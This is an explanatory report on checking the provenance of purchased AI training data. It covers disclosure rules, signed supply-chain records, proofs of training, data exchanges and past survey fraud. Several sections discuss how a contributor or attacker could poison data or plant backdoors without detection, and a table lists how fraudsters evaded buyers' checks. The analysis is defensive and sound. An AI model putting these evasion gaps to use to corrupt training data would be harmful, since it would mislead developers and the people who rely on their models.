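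### Do these summaries hide more than they show?

Orr calls current disclosures vague and ineffective, but doubts that more detail of the same kind would help much. He argues that a list of what a dataset contains doesn't explain why the developer chose it or how people made decisions along the way. Building a dataset involves a lot of improvisation, but the documents are written afterwards and present it as a tidy sequence of steps, so readers don't learn that people could have decided differently. Orr adds that outsiders still know almost nothing about how developers acquire licensed and labelled data or judge its suitability, which is the part that concerns a data marketplace.

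The best defence of the summaries is that they have a narrower purpose. The AI Act's stated aim is to help people such as copyright holders use their rights, so a summary should be "generally comprehensive" rather than technically detailed. Hugging Face's *AI Data Transparency Remarks for NAIAC Panel* (2024) accepts that minimal information about sources won't make developers fully accountable, but argues that other rules can't work without it. For example, a regulator can't ask for the contract behind a dataset it has never heard of. Tech Policy Press' *What Data Was Your AI Trained On* defends the California law as ordinary consumer protection, like the ingredients list on a cereal box. *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, from the same outlet, suggests that the EU's rule may do more for openness than anything before it.

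A public statement can also be useful even if nobody can check it when it is published. Shen and colleagues expect complaints from data workers and vendors to prompt some of the checking. If a developer has publicly denied using chatbot output, a contractor who knows that a project relied on it can contradict the denial, and the developer then has to explain a false statement to a regulator. But the statement has to be specific, because a contractor can't contradict a claim that the training data include "synthetic data and human-labelled data", which would be true of almost any model.

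Orr is right about the vagueness, but detecting bad purchases may require less than an account of every decision. If developers listed their vendors and purchase dates, researchers could connect a known bad supplier to particular models. Developers would object that this reveals their methods to competitors, and the worry about Mercor's breach shows that they take such secrets seriously. They could instead give the list in confidence to a regulator, which could still use it to trace a fault.

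### Would a marketplace get better records by refusing undocumented listings?

Requiring dataset documents would certainly produce more of them. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, requires a Croissant file with details of collection and labelling for every dataset submitted in 2026. Arda and colleagues cite a survey from the previous year in which 16% of authors reported difficulties with submission, mainly with hosting the data or generating the Croissant file. Similar inconvenience would be unlikely to drive data sellers out of a profitable market.

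Better records would also save buyers time. According to the OASIS charter, IBM reported that the Data Provenance Standards cut the time needed to clear a dataset for use by 58% for outside data and 62% for its own. IBM helped write the standards, and it acknowledges in its case study that other changes to technology and procedure contributed. The figures also measure speed, not accuracy, so faster clearance based on a false but correctly formatted entry would count as an improvement.

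How reliable the entries would be depends on which fields the marketplace makes compulsory. AI Alliance's *Dataset Specification*, a draft for a catalogue of open datasets, requires a licence, a list of sources, a unique identifier, the dates of collection and a description of who or what produced the original data, including whether they are synthetic. The sections on how people labelled the data, and who they were, are optional. A marketplace with these rules would refuse the medical questions if Alder left out the date, but would accept them if Alder left out who chose the answers.

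Making every field compulsory could be worse, because some sellers don't know the answers. The administrator of a bankrupt startup may have no idea who wrote each file or whether an AI helped. If blanks aren't allowed, the administrator will write something plausible or have a chatbot do it. AI is already fairly good at filling in these forms. When Arda and colleagues had a model fill in all 30 fields from research papers, reviewers rated 83% of the entries fully correct, even though many of the papers didn't cover every field and the correct entry for a missing one was a blank. Given a vendor's brochure instead, the same software could produce a complete and official-looking record based on advertising.

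A better rule would accept "unknown" as an answer and show it to buyers. Buyers would probably pay less for a dataset with many unknowns, so a vendor that had kept good records would finally earn something from them. Sourcelume, an open-source project for publishing provenance records, already offers a similar option for models. *Tiny model, full provenance* (Nierbeck and Goodyear, 2026) explains that a developer can mark its disclosure as complete, partial or undisclosed. Sourcelume gives each record a fixed address and a standard form so that other people can compare it with what they know, but it doesn't judge whether the record is true.

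The marketplace could also ask for facts that an honest vendor already has and a dishonest one would have to invent. Alder paid 40 doctors, so it has their names, the dates they worked and the amounts it paid them. It could easily publish a date and a code number for the doctor with each answer, which would keep the names private. A vendor that had generated all 6,000 answers in an afternoon would have to invent 40 doctors with believable working hours, and produce matching payment records if the marketplace asked for them. These checks would not stop a real doctor from using a chatbot or planting answers, because the payments would be genuine.

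Spot checks would give sellers a reason to get the entries right. If the marketplace investigates 5% of listings at random, a vendor with false entries in 20 listings has a 64% chance that at least one is investigated. A startup that is closing down and selling its only archive faces a 5% chance, so the marketplace would have to check a far larger share of such one-time listings to deter false entries equally well.

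## Which protections for software supply chains carry over to datasets?

Most of the record that Alder filled in for its medical questions depends on Alder's word. Software companies have a similar problem, because they build products from packages that strangers wrote and that pass through several websites. They have developed ways to sign each step so that a user can check what happened to a package before it arrived. These methods can also detect changes to a dataset, but they can't show that the original data were right.

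### Hashes, signatures and public logs

A hash reveals any later change to a file, because a good hash function makes it practically impossible to find two files with the same hash. For a large dataset, the vendor can hash every record and then combine the hashes in pairs until one remains, which forms a Merkle tree. Changing any record changes the final hash. The vendor can also prove that one record belongs to a set of 6,000 by supplying about 13 other hashes instead of the whole set.

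An attacker who replaces a file may be able to replace its published hash too. Signatures protect against this. The vendor uses a secret key to compute a signature from the hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key produced the signature.

A signed hash still doesn't show what the signer is claiming about the file. The in-toto framework provides a standard form for such claims. According to *Agentic process evidence* (2026), an in-toto statement identifies one or more files and gives the type of claim and the claim itself. For example, it could pair the hash of a file of 150 answers with the claim that Doctor 07 submitted them on 12 March. A signed statement is called an attestation. The buyer can also specify who should carry out each step and in what order, then check the attestations against that plan.

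SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of guidelines for making these records harder to forge. It has no levels for data collection, so the last column of the table is only an analogy.

| Level | Requirement for software | Rough equivalent for Alder |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Alder sends the file without a record |
| 1 | A record of how the package was built | Alder writes its own record, which it could easily forge |
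| 2 | A hosted platform creates and signs the record | The doctors write in another firm's labelling tool, which signs the record |
| 3 | The platform also isolates each job and keeps its signing key out of users' reach | Alder's staff cannot interfere with the tool or get at its key |

SLSA expects level 2 to deter people who face legal or financial risk, which probably includes an established vendor.

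Signing keys are a weakness because people lose them and thieves copy them. Sigstore, a signing service, avoids long-lived keys. The signer logs in with an existing account, receives a short-lived certificate, and signs the file. Sigstore then adds the signature to a public log in which nobody can change an entry unnoticed. A vendor could use this for a private dataset, since the log needs only the dataset's hash.

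The log doesn't show how a file reached the buyer. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that the same signed file looks identical whichever site distributes it. If a broker resold Alder's dataset without permission, the copy would still have Alder's valid signature.

### A signed chain for 6,000 medical questions

Suppose Alder's doctors write their answers in another firm's labelling tool, and Alder sells the dataset through an exchange. A complete chain might look like this.

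| Step | Signer | Signed claim |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | The labelling tool | This account submitted these 150 questions and answers on this date |
| Merging | Alder | This dataset combines 40 files with these hashes |
| Review | The second doctor's account | These are the verdicts on 600 of the answers |
| Conversion | Alder | This script turned the merged file into the one for sale |
| Listing | The exchange | Alder's account uploaded this file on this date |

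Each signature proves only that the signer made the claim. The chain is useful because the buyer can check the claims against each other. If a hacker changes 60 answers in Alder's storage after the doctors submit them, the merged records no longer match the hashes that the labelling tool signed, and the buyer can identify all 60. The buyer can also run the conversion script on the merged file and compare the result with the delivery, so it doesn't have to trust Alder about that step.

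This protection depends on who controls the first signature. If Alder signs the doctors' work itself, then Alder, or an attacker who takes over the signing system, can replace answers before signing them. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, warn that a compromised system can attach valid signatures to tampered output, citing the LiteLLM attack that reached Mercor as an example.

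### Systems for machine learning

Researchers at Intel extended the signed chain from the dataset to the trained model. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes software that hashes everything entering or leaving a training pipeline. The pipeline runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that even the machine's operator cannot easily interfere with. At the end of each step, the software signs a record with a key generated in the protected area. Each record includes the hashes of earlier ones, so a verifier can trace a model back to its data.

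In preliminary tests, Atlas added less than 8% to training time, but the tests covered only fine-tuning of small models, including BERT, which has about 110 million parameters. The prototype's protected area is on an Intel processor, while most large models train on graphics processors (GPUs). Spoczynski and colleagues found that GPUs still lacked support for such checks. Atlas also compares each file's hash with a known good hash, called a golden value. For purchased data, the golden value would normally come from the vendor, so if the vendor registered a poisoned dataset, that dataset's hash would become the golden value.

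Checking every record whenever a model trains on it can be slow. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) speeds this up by computing the records' hashes on the GPU. With a set of 50,000 small photographs, authentication took 13% of the time spent loading and preparing the data, compared with 41% on a CPU. With about 40,000 short texts, it took 5% instead of 76%. The extra hashes and labels increased storage by 5% to 6.5%.

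Sentry also handles data from several suppliers. Training software usually shuffles their records together, and an ordinary hash of a whole file changes if the order does. Sentry therefore labels each record with its supplier and adds up each supplier's record hashes using a method that gives the same total in any order. It then compares each total with the one the supplier signed. If this check runs during training, the developer discovers a swapped record only after the model has trained on the whole dataset once. Sentry also works only on NVIDIA's GPUs, and its tests used small datasets.

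A developer could also check signatures before any data reaches the training system. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes a gate that checks the signatures and in-toto attestations of incoming files, then admits, quarantines or blocks them.

### What a perfect chain would miss

If every signature in Alder's chain is valid and nobody has stolen a key, the buyer's ability to detect a fault depends mostly on whether the fault arose before or after the first signature.

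| Fault | How it happened | Would the chain reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | A hacker changed 60 answers in Alder's storage | Yes |
| Poisoning | A doctor submitted 60 planted answers | No |
| Mislabelling | Alder's merging script paired 180 answers with the wrong questions | Yes, because the tool signed each question and answer together |
| Mislabelling | The doctors copied 180 doses from an outdated guide | No |
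| Undisclosed synthetic data | Alder replaced a doctor's 150 answers with a chatbot's | Yes |
| Undisclosed synthetic data | The doctor pasted in 150 answers from a chatbot | Only if the tool also recorded how the doctor wrote them |

Some proposals can be read as promising more than this. Stokes, England and Kane, in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, say that a system's integrity "is assured" if the hashes confirm its data, software and model. That is reasonable for the attacks they describe, in which an insider or someone on the network alters a finished dataset, but not for attacks in which a contributor poisons the original. SLSA, by contrast, lists code quality and malicious producers among the things it doesn't cover. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) also warns against treating a signed record as proof that a system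 is safe or meets its requirements.

Valid signatures don't prove that 40 doctors exist either. SLSA deliberately allows pseudonyms, which suits open-source software, where an account can build a reputation over years of public work. But Alder could open 40 new accounts in an afternoon. The labelling tool's operator would have to check medical licences before its signature could show that a doctor wrote the data.

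A signed chain is more useful once someone finds a fault. If a buyer recognises one planted answer, the chain identifies the account that submitted it, and Alder can't quietly edit the record to blame someone else. This could help the buyer get a refund.

### Where datasets differ from software

SLSA advises users to trust code rather than individuals, because anyone with access to source code can analyse it. A doctor's answer in a dataset has no source code. The closest equivalent is whatever the doctor knew or looked up, and asking the same doctor again would produce different text. SLSA also traces software back only as far as material that people "directly authored or reviewed", but many faults in purchased data arise at or before that point.

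SLSA's advice to have a second person review each change carries over better. SLSA suggests that such a review could have stopped a contractor who altered the code of SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange, to redirect money to themself. A second doctor who read all 6,000 of Alder's answers would have a fair chance of noticing the unsafe doses, but each answer would require another fee.

Software users can sometimes check a program by rebuilding it from source. If the result is identical, nobody tampered with the build. This doesn't work for trained models. A GPU may add the same numbers in a different order each time, and because it rounds along the way, the totals differ slightly. These differences grow over many training steps, so two runs can produce different models even if nobody tampered with either. Cesarano and Monperrus therefore suggest repeating only the predictable steps, such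 as data preparation, and using signed records of the procedure to check the training itself.

They also argue that SLSA and in-toto can't represent a product with several parents, such as a merged model. That claim seems too strong, since SLSA describes a build as turning a set of inputs into a set of outputs, and Alder's merger of 40 files would fit that description. A more serious weakness is that SLSA requires only a best effort to list all the inputs. A product's level also doesn't depend on the levels of its inputs, so a dataset assembled at level 3 could include a file that nobody signed.

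Filtering or rewriting a dataset requires extra documentation. A filter doesn't change the hashes of the records it keeps, but the buyer can't tell which records it removed unless someone kept a list. If a developer uses an AI to rewrite the records, as some do with web text, every hash changes. The developer then has to store a link from each new version to its original, but the link doesn't show whether the AI preserved the meaning.

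### Recalling one supplier's data

A software company can usually replace a faulty package and rebuild its product, but deleting a faulty record from a dataset does not change a model already trained on it. The only sure way to remove the record's influence is to train the model again without it.

Finding the affected models can be hard too. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a collection of five billion captioned images, contained 1,008 cases of child sexual abuse material. The Observatory recommended withdrawing models trained on the collection where feasible. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that the withdrawal could not be automated because no software connected the dataset to the models derived from it. An exchange that keeps a list of customers could at least notify everyone who bought a dataset from it.

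Suppose Alder's 6,000 answers are part of a million training records from 20 suppliers. To remove them and retrain, the developer needs to have kept:

- the supplier of every record, including all the suppliers of a record that arrived more than once
- the links between rewritten records and their originals
- a list of the models trained on Alder's data, and of any models that learned from those models' output
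- the other suppliers' data, in the versions used for training, along with the code and settings
- a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from before it saw any of Alder's data, unless the developer is willing to start again.

Whether a clean checkpoint exists depends on the order of the training data. If the developer shuffled all the records together, the first of Alder's would appear after about 170 others on average, so even the earliest checkpoint would probably come after it. If the developer trained on Alder's data in a separate final stage, it could return to the checkpoint just before that stage. A recall would then be much cheaper, although that order may not produce the best model.

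### Proving which data a model trained on

After a recall, a customer or regulator may want evidence that the developer left out Alder's data. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a check in which the developer gives a trusted verifier its data, code and checkpoints.

The developer first uses the hashes of all the training data to compute a random seed, which determines the model's starting settings and the order of the data. Altering one record afterwards would produce a completely different order, so the developer can't easily invent a false dataset to fit the finished model. The verifier then tests whether each checkpoint is unusually good at predicting the data it was supposedly just trained on, because models memorize recent examples best. The verifier can also repeat suspicious parts of the training run. Excluding these repeats,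 the checks use about 1.3% as much computing power as the original run, because the verifier tests only 1% of the data.

Choi and colleagues ran their main experiments on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. Their checks could distinguish honest parts of a run from parts that had secretly skipped 5% of the data. Secret additions are harder to detect because the verifier doesn't know which records to test. The method can't yet detect planted backdoors and can miss small additions, so a developer who kept Alder's 6,000 answers in the million-record set (0.6%) might escape notice. It also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own scored attempts, because those attempts don't exist before training begins. This excludes many of the practice tasks that vendors sell.

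The verifier in this scheme sees all the developer's secrets. A zero-knowledge proof could avoid that, because it shows that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. The developer would publish a commitment to the dataset and another to the model. Each commitment hides its contents and prevents the developer from changing them. The developer would then prove that training on the committed dataset produced the committed model.

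Proofs of training are difficult to produce because they require so much computation. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) produced proofs for individual steps of LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original model unchanged. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes proof of a full training run as "prohibitively expensive" for large language models and proves a property of the finished model instead. The table compares these systems with two earlier ones that Liang and colleagues discuss.

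| System | Largest model | What the proof covers | Proving time | Time for commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkPoT (2023) | 1,000 parameters | Training of a simple statistical model | 10 minutes | 1 hour |
| Kaizen (2024) | 10 million | One training step | 15 minutes | 4 minutes |
| zkLoRA | 13 billion | One fine-tuning step on one example | 4 minutes | 9 minutes |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | The finished model's score on a short text | 2 minutes | About 30 minutes |

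Fine-tuning the 13-billion-parameter model on Alder's answers one at a time would take 6,000 steps. At zkLoRA's speed, the proofs would take about 17 days on one GPU, or 56 days if the developer had to repeat all the commitments at every step. Many GPUs could in principle share the work, so proving a small fine-tuning run may be practical. But pretraining involves far more data and adjusts all the model's parameters.

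zkLLMPoT is faster partly because it doesn't cover training. The developer commits to the finished model, an auditor chooses some test texts, and the developer proves how well the model predicts them. Because the auditor chooses the texts after the commitment, the developer can't tune the model to the test. However, the result doesn't show which data the model learned from. The reported times also add up measurements of the main operations on artificial inputs, so a complete proof for a real model may take longer.

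Other designs let an auditor query the hidden dataset. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes ZkAudit, in which the developer commits to the data and the model and later proves that its answers to an auditor's questions about them are correct. An auditor could ask whether any record's hash matches one of Alder's. But a developer who had trivially changed each of Alder's records could truthfully answer no.

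A proof of training also takes the committed dataset as given. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) explicitly assumes that the developer can't forge the dataset. An auditor could make forgery harder by requiring a supplier's signature on every record, but the 60 answers that Alder's doctor planted would meet that requirement.

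## What do existing data exchanges check before a sale?

The large commercial exchanges check who the seller is and mostly leave checking the data to the buyer. China's state-backed exchanges also help arrange reviews of sellers' rights and legal compliance. But most Chinese data trading still happens outside these exchanges, so their record provides little evidence of how well strict checks would work.

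### Three commercial exchanges

The table compares the rules of AWS Data Exchange, Snowflake Marketplace and Databricks Marketplace, which belongs to a data-analysis company.

| | AWS Data Exchange | Snowflake Marketplace | Databricks Marketplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller | Must come from an eligible country, give tax and bank details if it charges money, and pass a review by AWS staff | Must be a registered business or non-profit; Snowflake checks its profile | Must apply and describe itself accurately; Databricks may ask for more information |
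| Data | AWS may review or test any product | No routine review of datasets, but Snowflake may look after a credible complaint | Databricks "validates" a version of the product but accepts no duty to review it |
| Rights | Seller guarantees that it has them | Seller guarantees that it has them | Seller guarantees that it has them |
| Personal data | Seller chooses one of four categories; selling non-public personal data requires an extra review | Seller describes any personal data; public listings may not reveal sensitive kinds | Seller describes any personal data; sensitive kinds are banned |
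| Use of AI | No rule in the general seller terms | Sellers of AI products must name the model; no such rule for datasets | No rule in the provider policies |
| Responsibility for faults | Seller | Seller | Seller |

AWS appears to do the most to vet sellers. According to its *FAQs*, AWS staff carry out a "detailed review" of each seller before it can list data. AWS also reserves the right to test products at any time, for example to check that their descriptions are accurate, but doesn't commit to doing so.

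Snowflake is more explicit about what it leaves out. It scans applications for security problems and tests whether they work, but it does not review datasets "in the normal course". Snowflake's *Provider workflows* gives about one business day for checking a seller's profile, and Snowflake also promises a decision on each listing within a day. That is enough time to read a description, but one person checking Alder's 6,000 medical answers in an eight-hour day would have less than five seconds for each.

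On Databricks, a seller has to reach the "Validated" tier before it can list anything. Under the March 2025 *Data Partner Program Overview*, sellers reach this tier by submitting an "integration" for review, so validation may mean little more than that the product works on Databricks' platform. A buyer could easily take it to mean that someone had checked the records. Under the same terms, sellers don't promise Databricks that their data will be "correct or complete".

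A buyer who wants that promise has to get it in its own contract with the seller, because the operators of these exchanges leave the sale to the buyer and seller. AWS, for example, is not a party to their contracts. It requires sellers to state a refund policy, but the buyer has to ask the seller for the refund. AWS pays sellers the money it has collected at the end of each month, so a seller may be paid long before the buyer finishes testing the data.

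Snowflake's *Provider and consumer policies* require anyone who sells a product that uses a language model to name the model and its version, but there is no matching rule for a dataset that a language model wrote. Alder's claim that doctors wrote the answers without AI would break Snowflake's general rule against inaccurate descriptions. A vendor that didn't mention whether AI was used might not break any rule.

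Alder would probably get onto all three exchanges because it is a real company, it has contracts with its doctors, and its questions contain no patients' records. After the sale, a buyer might notice the 180 outdated doses and complain, but complaints and ratings would do little about the chatbot answers or the backdoor.

### Rules written for other kinds of data

The exchanges' priorities make more sense for the data they were built to sell. AWS lists more than 3,500 products, including company revenues, satellite images, weather forecasts and foot traffic. A buyer of weather data mainly needs to know which places the data cover and how often the seller publishes updates, and Snowflake's rules require accurate descriptions of both. Many buyers can also check a forecast against the weather a few days later.

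Some of these rules don't suit training data. Databricks requires sellers to update datasets as often as makes sense, ideally close to real time. An AI developer usually wants the dataset to stay fixed, so that it trains on the same version it inspected.

AWS handles this better for data sold as files. It copies the dataset when the seller publishes it, and buyers use that copy. The seller has to publish any change as a new revision, and AWS notifies subscribers. A hacker who altered Alder's own files after publication would not affect the version already on sale. But AWS also lets sellers offer direct access to their own storage, and those buyers get whatever is there at the time.

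Snowflake allows one profile per legal entity, so an expelled seller would have to set up another company to return. The rule doesn't cover a vendor's contributors, who have no profile on the exchange.

Snowflake also has a form of certification for applications. Under its terms, the seller can hire an independent auditor, and Snowflake may then display that the product has an audit report. Snowflake accepts no liability for the report's accuracy. An exchange could offer something similar for datasets, although the seller would still choose and pay the auditor.

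### What Hugging Face scans for

The free hub Hugging Face inspects files more consistently than the paid exchanges say they do, but it looks for a different kind of danger. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the hub scans every file for malware each time a user uploads a change. It also looks for passwords and access keys that users left in files by mistake, and for malicious code in pickle files, which can run a program when someone opens them. Cisco supplies an updated version of the malware scanner.

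These scans protect the computer that opens the file. A poisoned training example is usually ordinary text, so a dataset with 250 of them could pass every scan and carry an "ok" badge. Even when the scanner finds malware, the platform's documented response is to warn users and advise the owner to remove the file.

Automatic scanning takes little effort because an exchange can run the same software on every file. It could check all its listings for duplicate records or missing answers in a similar way, but a virus scanner can't detect a wrong dose of a medicine.

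### China's supervised exchanges

China has made the largest attempt to bring data trading into official venues. Its first exchange opened in Guiyang in 2015, and a 2021 law called for the state to regulate and develop such exchanges. A sale can involve several checks, according to *The People's Republic of Data*, an August 2026 staff brief from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises the US Congress.

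1. Registration. A buyer typically has to register as a company with a named legal representative.

2. Rights. Under trial rules from July 2026, authorised reviewers can confirm that a firm has the right to hold, use or manage data, after examining how it collected or processed them.

3. Compliance. Exchanges put traders in touch with firms that review whether a product complies with the law. Shanghai's exchange published guidelines in 2023 that require a security assessment and a regulator's consent before anyone transfers "important data", a legal category of sensitive data.

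4. Preparation and listing. Other firms clean, package and value the data, and the seller lists the product where buyers can compare it with others.

The rights check comes closest to checking provenance. A reviewer who asked Alder how it collected its data would learn about the 40 doctors and might ask for their contracts, but would have no particular reason to ask whether any of them used a chatbot.

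In July 2025, two Chinese agencies published an optional model contract for data intermediaries, *数据中介服务合同（示范文本）*. It calls for both sides to vet each other thoroughly before a deal.

China is also developing a standard for assessing the data themselves. USCC describes an "AI-Ready" grade based on whether a dataset is technically usable for training, needs little further processing and measurably improves a model. A test of the last criterion would resemble an ablation run and miss the same problems.

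### Should an exchange also sell data?

In February 2026, the National Data Administration and three other Chinese agencies issued guidelines on three types of firm that help data change hands: data exchanges, companies that run data platforms, and data merchants. Han Kun Law Offices' *新法规目录* (2026) dates the guidelines to 3 February. The National Data Administration's *National Data Work Conference Calls for Accelerated Cultivation of Three Types* (2026) had singled out the same types of firm a month earlier. Cheng's *China to boost AI-focused data trading* (2026) reported that the guidelines also encourage these firms to work more closely with AI companies.

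An exchange that also sells data has a reason to approve its own products, so a 2022 policy called for separating the roles of exchange and merchant. Liu, Wei and Liu (2026), in *我国数据流通服务体系研究*, would enforce the separation only once the market matures. Until then, they want existing exchanges to keep both roles to build up trade. Two of the three work for the Shanghai and Jiangsu exchanges, which would benefit from the delay. Their argument has some force, since an exchange with hardly any trade can't support itself on supervision fees, but the conflict of interest would last as long as the market stayed small.

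Hou and Shi (2026) point out in *数据交易所的双重属性及规则建构* that Chinese exchanges are companies that are supposed to compete, yet also manage the trading on their own platforms. They propose treating exchanges as gatekeepers with explicit duties and having a regulator assess how well they carry these out. They also mention a worry that exchanges might extend their authority to deals made elsewhere.

### How much do the Chinese exchanges trade?

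These are USCC's figures for the four exchanges with annual totals, in yuan. (One billion yuan is about $150 million.)

| Exchange | Opened | Trade in 2023 | Total since opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen | 2022 | 5 billion | Not given |
| Guiyang | 2015 | 2 billion | 5 billion by August 2024 |
| Beijing | 2021 | 2 billion | 4.5 billion by June 2024 |
| Shanghai | 2021 | 1.1 billion | 2.5 billion by June 2024 |

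The four largest exchanges together traded about 10 billion yuan in 2023. Estimates of China's whole data market exceed 200 billion yuan a year, so these exchanges handled roughly 5% of it at most. But USCC also reports that the share of data transactions going through official exchanges rose from under 5% in 2021 to around 20% in 2024. In a market of 200 billion yuan, 20% would be 40 billion, four times what the four largest exchanges traded in 2023.

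Part of the explanation is probably that the 20% includes deals that the parties agreed privately and only registered with an exchange. If a developer buys a dataset from a vendor for a million yuan this way, the exchange can add a million yuan to its total although it played no part in choosing or inspecting the data. USCC warns that it is often unclear whether published totals include such deals, or whether they cover one year or several, and that some figures conflict.

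Some exchanges have also inflated their trading figures on purpose. Fu and Zheng (2025) find in *Why Have "On-Exchange" Data Trading Institutions Performed Poorly?* that institutions with little genuine trade have "transferred" or "padded" transactions to look busy. Transferring presumably means recording deals that would have taken place elsewhere anyway. A buyer who chose an exchange for its high turnover could therefore be overestimating how many customers had tested its data.

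Official valuations have had similar problems. Since 2024, Chinese firms have been able to count data as an asset on their balance sheets, and some have raised money by selling securities backed by data. USCC reports that regulators stopped approving new ones in June 2026 because of questionable standards. People in the industry said the data were unlikely to earn much and that repayment depended largely on outside guarantees. Firms that want data on their books for financial reasons may not care much whether the labels are right.

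### Why trade stayed outside

Fu and Zheng blame the disappointing results on an immature market with five features. The examples here apply each one to AI training data.

- Data trading is usually a side effect of other business. A vendor may supply accounting tasks as part of a larger contract that includes recruiting experts and testing the model, so there is no separate dataset to list.
- Data products aren't standardised. Two sets of 10,000 tasks can differ so much in difficulty that a common price per task makes little sense.
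- Several parties may have rights in the same data, and copying is easy. A company's archive can involve employees, customers and suppliers, while one leaked copy may destroy its resale value.
- Sellers know more than buyers, which makes searching and negotiating expensive.
- A sale can harm outsiders. For example, customers may lose privacy when a company sells its emails, and the risk of complaints discourages firms from trading.

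Better inspection would mainly help with the fourth problem and perhaps with part of the second. An exchange could check every label perfectly and still fail to attract a vendor whose customers want made-to-order work.

Fu and Zheng also argue that the exchanges have strayed from their original aims, offer weak services, and duplicate what other intermediaries already do. They write that "data trading does not necessarily need data trading centers". They recommend that the government stop treating trade on an exchange as better than legal trade elsewhere, and that it supply rules and public data instead of pushing firms to trade. Exchanges would become service providers.

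Supporters think the system needed time and clearer rules. In *New Policy on Data Circulation Service Institutions Implemented* (2026), Tan Tianyi, a researcher at the Guangzhou Data Exchange, calls the draft of the February guidelines a forward-looking roadmap for resolving the industry's main bottleneck. Coordination has improved. In May 2024, 24 exchanges agreed to align their naming, trading procedures and security measures. By the end of 2025, according to the head of the National Data Administration, at least 4,000 connected exchanges, infrastructure operators and merchants offered more than 13,000 products and services. That is only about three each, but a shared catalogue could help developers find data they would otherwise miss.

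Demand for AI training data may bring the exchanges more work. The government reported more than 500 petabytes of "high-quality datasets" by September 2025 (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), though this figure includes data that nobody has bought. The online retailer JD has opened its own exchange for robot training data.

### Did strict checks help or drive sellers away?

USCC reports that datasets on local exchanges are often duplicates or of low quality, which suggests that strict checks have not attracted good sellers. It adds that low trading volumes make firms doubt that the exchanges have anything valuable, which resembles adverse selection. But the data may also have been poor from the start, since government agencies and state-owned firms supplied most of what Guiyang had sold by 2023. They were following a national policy and may have listed whatever they had.

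There is some evidence that supervision keeps sellers away from exchanges, but it doesn't show that they were avoiding an inspection of their labels. Chinese firms are unsure who owns data and what the law allows, which raises the cost of trading, but the data laws also apply to private deals. Large private technology companies distrust the state-led exchanges, especially after the government's crackdown on their industry in 2020. However, many of these companies don't want to sell their data to anyone because they see it as a competitive advantage.

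The most likely explanation is that strict content checks have barely been tested. The Chinese exchanges mainly examine rights and legal compliance, the commercial ones mainly examine the seller, and the Chinese exchanges have had too little genuine trade to show much about quality. The AI-Ready grade could provide a better test if exchanges published how many datasets failed it and why. Researchers could then have experts redo random samples from datasets that passed, and compare the error rate with that of similar data sold privately.

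## How was bad data caught in the survey and advertising trades?

Survey firms and advertisers bought data through intermediaries long before AI developers did, and some of the fraud in those trades has since been discovered. Insiders and outsiders exposed more of it than the intermediaries did. The most successful remedy worked because the victims could specify who was allowed to sell in their name.

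### A decade of invented survey answers

Op4G and Slice MR were American market research firms that paid panels of people small amounts to take surveys. A client might order answers from adults with a certain illness, and the firm would send the questions to suitable panel members and deliver the results. In April 2025, federal prosecutors charged eight people with conspiring to sell fabricated answers. According to *Eight Defendants Indicted in International Conspiracy to Bill $10 Million for Fraudulent*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of New Hampshire, three senior leaders at Op4G started the scheme in 2014 to increase revenue, and around 2018 they and others decided to move it to Slice.

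The conspirators recruited employees, relatives and friends to take the same surveys repeatedly while posing as different people. They called these recruits "ants". The *Plea Agreement* of Ryan Stoudt, a sales executive at both firms, describes ants in the United States, Serbia, India and Brazil (U.S. District Court, District of New Hampshire, 2025). Each had an ID number and a spreadsheet tab full of survey links. The conspirators sometimes mixed the ants' answers with real ones, a practice they called "scrambling the eggs".

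The two firms billed clients more than $10 million for tainted work between 2014 and the start of 2025. In the last six years, fabrication helped generate about 90% of their revenue. The share of fake answers may have been lower, since a survey with some real answers still counts as tainted.

Frank Hayden and Daniel Harriman pleaded guilty in February 2026 and Stoudt in March, according to *Third Man Pleads Guilty for Role in $10 Million International Fraudulent Market*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of New Hampshire. Frank Nappo has since pleaded guilty too, WZID reported in *Rye man pleads guilty in multi-million dollar fraud scheme*. The charge carries up to 20 years in prison, and Stoudt accepted joint liability for at least $9.5 million in restitution. The court had scheduled the first three sentencings for May and June 2026, but no sentence appears to have been reported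 by early December.

### How the ants got past the buyers' checks

Some clients did check the answers, and the conspirators had a response to each check.

| Buyer's check | How the conspirators evaded it |
|---|---|
| Discard surveys completed too quickly | They told ants how long to spend on each survey |
| Discard repeated answers from one internet address | They told ants to hide their addresses with VPN software |
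| Ask screening questions to exclude the wrong people | They told ants which answers would get them in |

In March 2020, Stoudt emailed four associates about an order for 10,000 completed surveys from adults with psoriasis or a related form of arthritis. Stoudt had tried the survey, thought it would take two or three minutes, and pointed out that it had no open-ended questions. At three minutes per survey, 20 ants could have filled the order by working 25 hours each. Multiple-choice answers also give a buyer no wording to compare.

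Checking a random sample of answers would have helped little, because nothing in the answer "I take this medicine" shows whether it is true. Suppose half the answers are invented and an inspector recognises one fake in 1,000. By the sampling formula used earlier for wrong labels, checking 100 answers would expose the fraud only about 5% of the time. If the buyer contacted 20 randomly chosen respondents and recognised half of the impostors, it would catch the fraud 99.7% of the time. But the buyer would need the respondents' names, which the vendor holds and may have promised to keep private.

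A research team in Pakistan could make this kind of check because its interviewers visited people at home. *Fraud in a population-based study of headache* describes how the team made a surprise visit to its centre in Multan, picked addresses at random, and could find only one of them. The people described in the Multan questionnaires also differed noticeably from those in the national census. The team excluded the data and repeated the survey.

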